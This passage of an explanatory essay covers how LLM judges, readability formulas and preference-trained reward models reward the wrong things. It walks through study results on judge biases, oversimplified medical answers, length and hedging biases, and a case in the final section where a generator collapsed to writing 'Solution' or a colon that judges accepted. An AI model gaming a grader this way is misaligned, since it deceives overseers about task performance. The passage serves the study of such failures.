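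A model can also rate a text highly for literary quality without judging whether it makes sense. If Heilig had asked the same models what happened in the scene, or whether a reader could follow it, they might have marked the nonsense down. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a single quality score as a reward, because that score would push a generator towards such sentences even if the model could have recognised them as nonsense when asked a different question.

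Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The story includes no comment from OpenAI. If he is right, the fix has the same limit as ETS's detector, because it catches known examples but doesn't change what the grader rewards.

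### The scrambled-story test

Whether a judge rejects nonsense can depend on the wording of the question it is asked. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of open models with about seven billion parameters each, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published copies from several points in training. The *base* model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

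Each model compared 60 very short stories with copies whose words were in random order. Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so instead of asking for a written verdict, the researchers showed the model both texts, labelled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was more creative. They then recorded the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next word. They averaged the results over both display orders, then repeated the test with "better" in place of "creative". The table shows how often each model preferred the intact story.

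| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 40% | 98% |

The pass mark was 80%. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but every judge trained beyond the base stage failed when asked which was more creative. The OLMo-2 judges failed because they mostly answered "A" regardless of which text was in that position, which gives an average score near 50%. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, and it put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so it wasn't failing to answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual", and scrambled text is very unusual.

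Because of a coding error, the second question read "The more better response". The researchers reran the test on both SFT judges with correct grammar, and the judges preferred the intact story 95% and 97% of the time. Putting the question in the chat format each model was trained on also made little difference.

The wording of the question even reversed one judge's preference for length. On pairs of intact stories, the final OLMo-2 judge's fitted preference implies that doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning "more creative" by about 7 percentage points but lowered its chance of winning "better" by about 11. The drop may be partly due to the researchers cutting stories off at 220 tokens, which sometimes left the longest ones ending mid-sentence. For the final Zephyr judge, doubling the length raised a story's chance of winning under both wordings, by about 14 and 12 points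 respectively.

These results show that some judges detect degraded text, and that developers can easily check for this before they trust a judge's scores. But passing the check doesn't show that a judge understood the story. Shuffling destroys grammar along with meaning, so a judge could pass by measuring fluency alone, just as Pereira's simple statistical model assigned a higher probability to Chomsky's sentence about green ideas than to the same words reversed. BABEL's essays or Heilig's sentences would be a harder test, because much of their grammar is intact.

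Another of the study's checks left the grammar unchanged and paired a story written for the prompt with an intact story written for a different prompt. With "better" as the criterion, the judges chose the story that fitted the prompt between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reward from such a judge would do little to stop a generator from answering the wrong question in good prose, as the coaching schools may have taught their students to do.

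Larger judges may do much better on both tests. Nik Khah and Bahreini used ten prompts and one size of model, and they make no claim beyond these two families. But Heilig's results come from OpenAI's newest models at the time, so a more capable judge is not necessarily a safe one. Both findings might arise because the criteria "literary" and "creative" lead a judge to favour unusual words, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving Heilig's sentences to the same models under several different criteria.

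### Do judges prefer the prose that models write?

Some evidence suggests the opposite, that automated judges favour familiar writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that judges give predictable text higher scores than human raters do, and Tutone and colleagues (2026), who found that a judge of creative writing preferred the typical style of AI to the unpredictability of human stories. The name attached to a text also matters. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) concerns a bias towards human authorship in judgements of literary style, which its title attributes to both people and AI. A judge could have both biases, since one concerns the prose and the other concerns the stated author.

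Nik Khah and Bahreini examined whether training creates the preference for predictable prose. To measure predictability, they had a separate model read each story one token at a time. The model's surprise at each token was −ln p, where p was the probability it had given that token, and a story's score was its average surprise per token. Stories by Zephyr's base model scored 2.105, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% per token. After SFT the score fell to 1.581, or about 21% per token. OLMo-2's stories also became more predictable, but by less than 10%.

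The same models hardly changed as judges. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge showed an estimated increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable one. The data were too limited to rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so the study can't distinguish a preference for predictable prose from a preference for the prose of more heavily trained models.

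The obvious remedy was to collect pairs of stories from the same model that differed only in predictability, but this was surprisingly hard. When asked for a story it would consider improbable, Zephyr wrote melodrama about apocalypses and hidden rooms that was, if anything, slightly more predictable than its usual stories. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, did lower predictability, but it also produced a story that contradicted itself. In that story, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and someone then asks how the river can be missing from the map.

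The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six of the pairs. Eight pairs are very few, and half of them were extreme by design. Still, the result suggests that judges who favour predictable text may not be biased, because the less predictable story was often worse, at least with a model of this size.

### From the judge to the next generator

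Heilig also suspects that GPT-5 itself writes ornate prose because training rewarded it for text that other language models would score highly, whether or not people could make sense of it. His experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it measures only how GPT models score text. A model could learn both to write ornate prose and to favor it as a judge from the same training data, without either habit causing the other.

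He told AFP that when companies use models to judge one another's work, effects like this can pass from one version to the next, and that he had seen this in his own tests. A preference that persists from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is consistent with this, but it would also persist if OpenAI had trained each version on similar material. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to train copies of one model with and without a judge's scores as the reward and compare their writing.

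OpenAI has traced a smaller stylistic habit to a reward. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors*, reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% and of gremlins by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that the training signals for an optional "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally favoured metaphors about such creatures. The habit then spread to answers written without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add instructions telling the model to limit these metaphors. Shrivastava does not say whether an LLM judge supplied the reward. The episode supports only the part of Heilig's conjecture about spread, that a reward for style in one part of a model's training can change how the model writes elsewhere and that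 later versions can inherit the change.

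## What happens when a readability formula is the reward?

Tanprasert and Kauchak lowered Flesch–Kincaid grades by damaging finished text. Other researchers have used readability scores as rewards, so that the generator learns to improve them. The most informative case concerns patient education, where few people would argue against plainer answers. For *REPQA* (also circulated as *RephQA*), Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 533 questions that ordinary people ask about their health, with reference answers, from 27 public websites. Specialists in nursing and public health reviewed them. The team tested 25 language models, found that most missed the reading level requested in the prompt, and then tried to fix this with training.

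### A reward made of deductions

For each answer, the reward was

r = −(α|π − 6| + βρ + γν)

Everything inside the brackets is a deduction, so the best possible reward is 0. The team set α and β to 1 and γ to 50.

The first deduction is the distance between the answer's Flesch–Kincaid grade, π, and grade 6, the start of US middle school. An answer at grade 3 loses as much as one at grade 9, so the generator gains nothing by going below grade 6. But the formula can give a good answer a grade far from the target. One of the benchmark's reference answers, which explains why people call high blood pressure a "silent killer", is a single sentence of 33 words and 52 syllables, with a semicolon in the middle. Its grade is 15.9, which is postgraduate level in the paper's conversion table. Replacing the semicolon with a full stop, a change a patient would hardly notice, lowers the grade to 9.4 and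 the deduction from 9.9 to 3.4.

The second deduction, ρ, is the percentage of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms, which the team compiled from a Harvard medical dictionary. The reward includes it because the Flesch–Kincaid formula doesn't detect jargon. "Stent" and "gout" have one syllable each, so they count as easy words. If ρ enters the reward in percentage points, as the paper's definition suggests, one more medical term per hundred words lowers the reward as much as a one-grade increase in reading level.

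The last term, ν, flags trivial answers. The generator was trained on 36,060 health questions that had no reference answers, so the reward could not check an answer's content against one, and an answer that said nothing useful could have earned a high reward. Qiu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each answer was useful, and deducted 50 points if it was not. The judge's prompt rules out refusals, empty promises of general information and answers that merely rephrase the question.

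Three answers to the question "How do medicines lower cholesterol?" show how the terms interact. The first two are invented, and the third is an example of a useless answer from the team's prompt. The word list is assumed to include "statins", "ezetimibe" and "cholesterol" but none of the other words.

| Answer | Grade | Medical terms (% of words) | Reward without the flag | Reward with the flag |
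|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Statins make the liver produce less cholesterol. Ezetimibe stops the gut from absorbing it. Tell your doctor if statins give you muscle pain." | 6.4 | 17.4 | −17.8 | −17.8 |
| "Some medications can help to lower your numbers. Talk to your doctor about the option that is best for you." | 4.8 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| "I do not have enough information." | 6.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −50.4 |

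Without the flag, the refusal would score highest, because it is almost exactly at the target grade and contains no medical terms. The flag moves it to last place. But if the judge accepts the vague answer as useful, it still beats the informative one by more than 16 points. A lenient judge might accept it, since the patient would learn that drugs exist and whom to ask.

If GRPO compared these three answers as a group, the informative one would have an advantage of +0.26, the vague one +1.07 and the refusal −1.33, so both real answers would become more likely at first. Once the generator had stopped refusing, groups would contain only the other two, and the informative answer would have an advantage of −1 and the vague one +1. The flag would then have no further effect, because it only separates answers with some content from answers with none and doesn't measure how much content an answer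 has.

The deduction for medical terms also stays the same when the answer explains them. "Statins" lowers the score as much in "Statins are pills that make the liver produce less cholesterol" as it would in a sentence written for cardiologists. A generator can avoid the deduction by describing the pill without naming it, but then the patient can't look the drug up or ask a pharmacist about it. Filler also reduces the deduction, because ρ is a percentage. Adding 23 words of friendly small talk to the 23-word informative answer would halve the deduction from 17.4 to 8.7.

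### Singling out the medical words

To get around the uniform credit that *FIPO* criticises, Qiu and colleagues designed a variant, token-adapted GRPO, that puts more of the deduction on the medical terms themselves. An ordinary token has a weight of 1, and a token that belongs to a medical term has a weight of 3. The reward for each token is then

token reward = answer's reward × token's weight / average weight in the answer

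The team applied this only to the part of the reward that depends on medical terms. The Flesch–Kincaid part still applied equally to the whole answer, because the formula gives one grade for the whole text.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, one of them a medical term, and its reward for avoiding such terms is −5. The medical token has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, so the average weight is 1.2. The medical token therefore receives −5 × 3 / 1.2 = −12.5, and each of the others receives about −4.2. If the group's mean is −10 and its standard deviation is 5, standard GRPO would give all ten tokens an advantage of +1. The variant gives the ordinary tokens about +1.17 and the medical token −0.5, so the medical term becomes less likely even though the answer uses less jargon than the group's average.

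That is a sensible way to remove jargon, but the reward then measures the wrong thing more precisely in cases like the cholesterol question, where "statins" is the most useful word in the answer.

### Simpler answers with less in them

On average, the training lowered the grade level by 41.4% and the share of medical terms by 73.3%. Cuts of that size would take a text from grade 10 to grade 5.9, and from five medical terms per hundred words to 1.3. The text improved greatly on the reward's own measures, but its accuracy often fell, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to oversimplification. In one case they describe, the simplified text reduced several classes of cholesterol drug to a single vague sentence.

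Two language models measured accuracy here, without any patients taking part. GPT-4.1 turned each reference answer into a multiple-choice question. GPT-4o-mini then read the answer under evaluation and tried to choose the right option. It was told to rely only on that answer and to reply "I do not know" if the text did not settle the question. An answer counted as accurate if GPT-4o-mini chose correctly.

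GPT-4o-mini could often answer GPT-4.1's first questions without a relevant text, so the team added a filter. It kept a question only if GPT-4o-mini answered it correctly after reading the reference answer and incorrectly after reading an irrelevant text. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 had to write a new one. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses this condition and would send the good questions back.) The filter makes it more likely that a correct choice depends on the text.

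This procedure is much better than a readability score at detecting missing content, but it is a rather harsh test for an answer that a patient is supposed to read in half a minute. GPT-4.1 had instructions to make its questions as difficult as possible, and it could use wrong options that were true but absent from the reference answer. A plain answer could tell patients everything they needed and still fail because it left out the detail being tested. It could also include a true fact that was listed as a wrong option, which GPT-4o-mini might then choose. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from omissions like these, which would do patients little harm.

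### Lost meaning and lost information

A text can lose its meaning, as when a full stop lands in the middle of a clause or a translator writes that 66 countries "conduct the evidence". It can also be grammatical, clear and true but leave out something the reader needs, as the vague answer about cholesterol drugs does.

The patient-education results are evidence of the second failure. Qiu and colleagues describe answers that became too simple, and their cholesterol example omits information. Their reward could also have encouraged broken prose. It would have deducted 5.47 points for the grade level of the earlier carbon monoxide sentence when intact, but only 0.77 with the two misplaced full stops. A judge of usefulness might well have accepted the broken version, because it still contains the information. One plausible reason a generator would omit information instead is that modern language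 models very readily write vague, grammatical sentences but very rarely misplace full stops, and GRPO can only reinforce what the generator writes.

The accuracy score alone can't confirm this interpretation, because it counts a missing fact and a false one the same way. GPT-4o-mini should reply "I do not know" if an answer doesn't mention side effects, and choose the wrong option if the answer gives the wrong side effect. Reporting these two outcomes separately would take no extra work and would show how much of the lost accuracy came from omission.

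The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that patients would have learned less. GPT-4o-mini knows what "intermittent hypoxia" means, so it gets no benefit when a generator replaces the phrase with "your oxygen drops again and again", but a patient may understand only the replacement. Suppose the original answers contain 90% of the facts and a patient grasps half of those, for a total of 45%. If the simplified answers contain only 70% of the facts but the patient grasps 90% of those, the total rises to 63%. These numbers are invented, and others would give the opposite result. The experiment measured how much information was left in the text for a capable reader. It didn't measure how much patients would understand, and a readability grade is weak evidence of that.

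### Earlier attempts to protect the meaning

Researchers who trained systems to simplify text saw the risk from the beginning and rarely rewarded simplicity alone. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented DRESS, a system that rewrites one complex sentence at a time. Tanprasert and Kauchak later edited the output of Dress-Ls, a version of DRESS with an extra component for replacing difficult words.

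Zhang and Lapata had the opposite problem from vague medical answers, since their generator changed too little. In their collection of news articles, 73% of the words in the human simplifications also occurred in the original sentences, and in their Wikipedia data the figure was 83%. A generator that learned to imitate these examples mostly learned to copy. Reinforcement learning let them reward changes directly, using

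reward = 1 × simplicity + 0.25 × relevance + 0.5 × fluency

The simplicity reward was based on SARI. The relevance reward was the cosine similarity between the vectors a neural network produced for the original sentence and the new one. The fluency reward was the geometric mean of the word probabilities under a language model trained on simple sentences.

SARI had a weakness as a reward because most sentences in the training data had only one human simplification, which had often been paired with the original by a program that sometimes made mistakes. When the pairing was wrong, SARI could reward the generator for producing words that belonged to a different sentence. Zhang and Lapata therefore also computed SARI in reverse, treating the generator's output as the reference and scoring the human simplification against it. The reversed score made up nine tenths of the simplicity term. It estimates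 how good the human simplification is, but only if the generator already writes reasonable simplifications.

None of these three terms is a readability formula, and SARI requires a human-written version of every training sentence. SARI is still used where no alternative exists, as in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026). Readability formulas are appealing in large part because they don't require human-written versions.

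Later systems combined the formula with other rewards. Phatak and colleagues (2022) trained TESLEA, a simplifier for medical text, with rewards for Flesch–Kincaid grade, similarity of meaning to the source, and the everyday frequency of the words. The system in *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (2024) summarises biomedical papers for lay readers, and its reward combines a Flesch score, a length score and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained a system to rewrite scientific abstracts, with separate rewards for the formula's two components, short sentences and accessible words. It lowered the abstracts' reading level by about six US school grades, and the paper reports that they kept their factual accuracy.

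Measuring similarity to the source guards against the first kind of failure. If DRESS had turned a sentence about a composer's marriage into one about mosquitoes, its relevance score would have dropped. It is less clear that such a score protects against omission. "Some medications can help to lower your numbers" is on the same topic as a paragraph about statins and ezetimibe, and a measure that compresses each text into one list of numbers may score the two as fairly similar. The protection also depends on how heavily relevance is weighted. In DRESS, a 0.2 drop in relevance lowered the reward by only 0.05, so a 0.05 rise in the simplicity score was enough to offset it.

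The patient-education reward lacked even this protection. DRESS started from a sentence that already contained the information, but a model answering a health question has to supply it.

### Aiming at a level instead of a maximum

A reward that favours lower grade levels has no target level, so the one-word reply "No." would score better than any explanation. Developers can avoid this by rewarding closeness to a chosen grade level.

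*Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer, 2023) used a bell-shaped reward curve. The reward was 1 when a summary's readability score equalled the requested score, and it fell on either side, slowly at first and then steeply. Because the user chose the level, the same model could learn to write for a child or for a specialist.

*Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) rewards readability scores within a target range. Its system writes counterspeech (replies that push back against harmful or false claims) for readers with different levels of health literacy. For low literacy, the reward is highest for replies with a Flesch Reading Ease score between 80 and 100, where higher means easier. Two S-shaped curves make the reward rise near the lower limit, stay roughly level inside the range, and fall near the upper limit. This readability score makes up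 half the total reward. The other half is GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reply matches what users would want.

A flat top on the readability reward matters under GRPO because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. If all four replies fall well inside the target range, their readability rewards are almost equal, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings decide which replies become more likely. With a single target grade, as in the patient-education study, an answer at grade 6.0 always scores higher than an equally jargon-free answer at 6.8, and if everything else is equal, that small difference determines the whole update. Using a range avoids this, but then the LLM judge's ratings, which make up the other half of the reward, have to be trustworthy.

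But the patient-education reward also had a target for its grade, and accuracy fell anyway. One reason may be that the other half of its readability measure, the deduction for medical terms, had no target other than zero. An answer with two necessary terms therefore always scored lower than the same answer without them. Training with β set to zero, or with some share of medical terms allowed without penalty, would show how much of the lost accuracy came from this deduction. Qiu and colleagues point out that the right level depends on the question and that oversimplifying can remove important qualifications, but their reward used grade 6 for every question. The models they tested were also poor at working out which level a question needed.

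A target also makes it possible to penalise text for being too simple. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to rewrite difficult Russian for foreign learners at A1, A2 or B1, the three lowest of the six levels in the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages. They did not use a formula as a direct reward. The model wrote up to seven versions of each text, and a second model estimated each version's level. In their simplest setup, the version closest to the middle of the target level became the preferred example and the furthest became the rejected one. They then trained the first model on these pairs with DPO. For B1, the rejected version was the simpler one in 79% of pairs, so rewarding maximum simplicity would have reversed the preference in those pairs.

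The best model hit the target level 87% of the time, according to the same estimator that had selected its training examples. That estimator had learned to reproduce the scores of an older tool based on countable features, and on new texts it differed from the tool by half a level on average. The generator could therefore have learned some of the estimator's mistakes without lowering the 87% score. In a separate check of 60 texts, one annotator found that the grammar matched the target level in 75% of them.

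Three native speakers with training in linguistics also rated how well the 60 texts preserved the content of the originals. The ratings were especially high for A2 and B1, while A1 was the hardest level to write for. This is some evidence that a model can aim for a level without losing much of the content, at least when it has the original to work from and the texts average only 24 words. But the raters were not the learners the texts were written for. Native speakers can tell whether a fact is still in the text, but they are badly placed to judge whether a beginner in Russian would find it.

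## What do reward models trained on human preferences reward?

Unlike readability formulas, reward models are trained on raters' choices between answers. Raters can consider anything they notice, including whether an answer makes sense. But the training data contain only their choices, not their reasons, so the reward model learns whatever features best predict those choices.

### From choices to scores

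Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, adding a final layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of paired comparisons. In the form that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) use in *A Long Way to Go*, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

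The reward model gives two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so only the difference between the scores matters. Training lowers the loss, which for one pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose.

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so P, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A, is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Training raises A's score relative to B's with a strength of 1 − P, or 0.38. When the difference reaches 2, P is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the strength falls to 0.12. If the model instead scored A below B by 0.5, the loss would be 0.97 and the strength 0.62. Adding ten to both scores would change none of these figures. A high reward therefore predicts only that people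 will prefer the answer to ones with lower rewards, not that the answer is good.

Now suppose the raters compare many pairs of equally good answers in which one is 50 words longer, and they choose the longer one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which requires a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. From these comparisons alone, the reward model learns to add about 0.4 for 50 extra words.

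Optimisation then exaggerates the habit. If best-of-n selection has to choose between equally good answers, it takes the longest every time, not 60% of the time. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the policy that training aims at:

new probability ∝ starting model's probability × exp(r / β)

With β at 1, the longer answer's odds over the shorter one rise by a factor of exp(0.405), or 1.5, which equals the raters' odds of 60 to 40. With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, it is about 25,000. Real training usually stops well short of this limit but moves toward it, so the generator can come to produce longer answers almost every time even when raters only slightly prefer them.

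### How much of the reward was length?

Researchers had noticed for years that answers got longer after this kind of training. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement the extra length could explain. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method that most developers used before GRPO. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and treats the answer with more user upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, with instructions to make one worse.

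| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
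| Win rate of the longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To get the third row, the team sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. Training had made the WebGPT answers so much longer that few bands contained answers from both before and after, so the team also trained a version with a stronger KL penalty. The overall gain in that version was much smaller, and 15.1% of it remained within bands.

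Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that rewarded the generator only for coming close to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The results in the table are almost the same as with the learned reward. The win rates came from a panel of simulated annotators, made from OpenAI models with different prompts, and such judges may favour length. But that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the generator trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When they removed the KL penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. They suggest that the penalty prevented padding by repetition, so the generator had to make its answers longer by describing more.

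If they are right, rewarding length can sometimes add real content, at least while answers are short and the generator stays near its starting point. The result reflects worse on the reward models, which were trained on up to 100,000 comparisons but guided the generator hardly better than a word count would have.

Part of the reason is that length was easy to learn. The reward models made low-confidence predictions on most of their training pairs. When they made confident predictions, whether right or wrong, they mostly scored the longer answer higher.

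Removing pairs until long and short answers won equally often helped on only one dataset, Stack. The reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data agreed with the raters 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, it fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the generator trained with that reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257. The simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the standard version 57% of the time. Stack's technical answers may have other features that a reward model can easily learn when length no longer predicts the winner.

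### ODIN and other corrections for length

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, called heads, one for quality and one for length. The model is trained so that their sum predicts the raters' choices. An extra loss term pushes the quality head's correlation with the number of tokens towards zero and the length head's towards one. In the earlier example, the 0.405 for 50 extra words should end up in the length head. Developers then discard the length head and train the generator on the quality score alone.

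The test data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The volunteers preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The table shows how often two reward models agreed with the volunteers.

| Reward model | Raters preferred the longer answer | Raters preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

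With ODIN, overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 69.2%, and the correlation with length dropped to −0.03. But when raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN's accuracy was still below 50%. Some of this gap may not be due to bias. If longer answers in the collection tend to be better, raters may prefer a shorter one only narrowly or for unusual reasons, which would make their choice hard to predict. The quality head could also have learned features that correlate imperfectly with length.

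To check the effect on the generator, ODIN compared models whose answers had about the same average length. At each of three lengths, eight college students judged answers to 60 prompts and preferred the ODIN-trained models to models trained with a standard reward and a length penalty. The students were instructed to consider brevity and directness, so they were not typical of the raters whose choices cause the problem.

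Evaluators can also correct for a judge's preference for longer answers by computing a length-controlled win rate. They fit a model of the judge's choices with a separate term for the difference in length, then estimate how often an answer would win if both were equally long. Lamparth and colleagues cite Dubois and colleagues (2024) for this kind of control. Suppose a generator wins 65% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.62, and the fitted model attributes 0.40 of this to longer answers. Removing that part leaves 0.22, or a win rate of about 55%. The correction reduces the reward for padding, but it may also penalize length that a reader needed, and the statistics alone can't distinguish the two.

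By 2026 some reward models had the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer, and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

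Of the five reward models, an older one called DeBERTa performed at chance when the correct answer was short but often chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data specifically to remove a preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was padded. It is reasonable to mark down a 477-word answer to a simple sum, but these models could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

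To correct the trained models, Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) over the padded answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and treated the result as a direction representing verbosity. Removing the activations' component along that direction before the final layer reduced the bias in both the older and the newer models, without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

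The five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the one without the hedge higher. Raters may find direct answers easier to read, since there is less to process, but the hedge is the only part of a wrong answer that warns readers it may be wrong.

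Correcting for length can worsen the effects of this second preference. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO and one of the same reward models, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At λ = 0, training did not change the model's stated confidence or accuracy. At λ = 4 or 8, answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The overconfidence is probably partly because hedges use tokens. At λ = 4, omitting a ten-token hedge adds 0.4 points to the reward, on top of whatever the reward model already gives for sounding sure.

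Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and they prove that the usual tests can't detect it. Developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. A correction that removes the bias, one that moves it to another feature and one that overcorrects can all get identical scores on that set, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a generator produces after being optimised against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. They recommend optimising at least two different generators against the new reward and checking the answers for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

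### Bold type and goblins

Other features are even easier to add than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. It cites Zhang and colleagues (2025) for evidence that reward models can favour bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!" Raters may have good reasons for such preferences. A warning with "never" in bold could stop someone about to start the generator. But a reward model that had learned only to count asterisks would give the same score if "the" were in bold instead.

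A reward can also favour a particular image. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to its "Nerdy" reward. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI also compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

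During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks that answers from the reinforcement learning, including some that mentioned goblins, were among the examples that later models learned to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were legitimate.

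It's unclear from the account whether the reward came from human preferences, so we can't conclude that raters liked goblins. The instructions called for "playful use of language", and a goblin is a fair sign of playfulness. The reward may have measured the playfulness of each answer quite well and still produced a model that used the same joke everywhere, because a score for one answer doesn't reflect how often the reader has already seen the joke.

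### Reward for a colon

The shortest answer found so far to earn a reward is a single punctuation mark. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied LLM judges that read a question, a reference answer and a generator's response, and are asked to reply YES if the response matches the reference. These judges are not Bradley–Terry models, and their task looks much safer than predicting human preferences because they are given the correct answer.

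The team discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The generator had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently accepted as correct.

They then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Four of the responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were words or phrases that announce a solution, including the word "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses on one set of mixed factual and common-sense questions.

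| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The paper lists GPT-o1 and Claude 4 among the vulnerable judges, but their average error rate on these questions was below 1%. GPT-4o did worse on other sets, where punctuation alone caused errors up to 35% of the time.

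A judge that accepts "Thought process:" as an answer 67% of the time is enough to ruin a training run. A generator that gets fewer than 67% of such questions right receives more reward by writing "Thought process:" every time than by trying to answer. The incentive is stronger on difficult questions. Suppose a GRPO group of four responses contains three real attempts that fail, which receive a reward of 0, and one "Solution", which the judge accepts. The failed attempts get an advantage of −0.58 and "Solution" gets +1.73. No rater ever liked these responses, and a person would reject them immediately.

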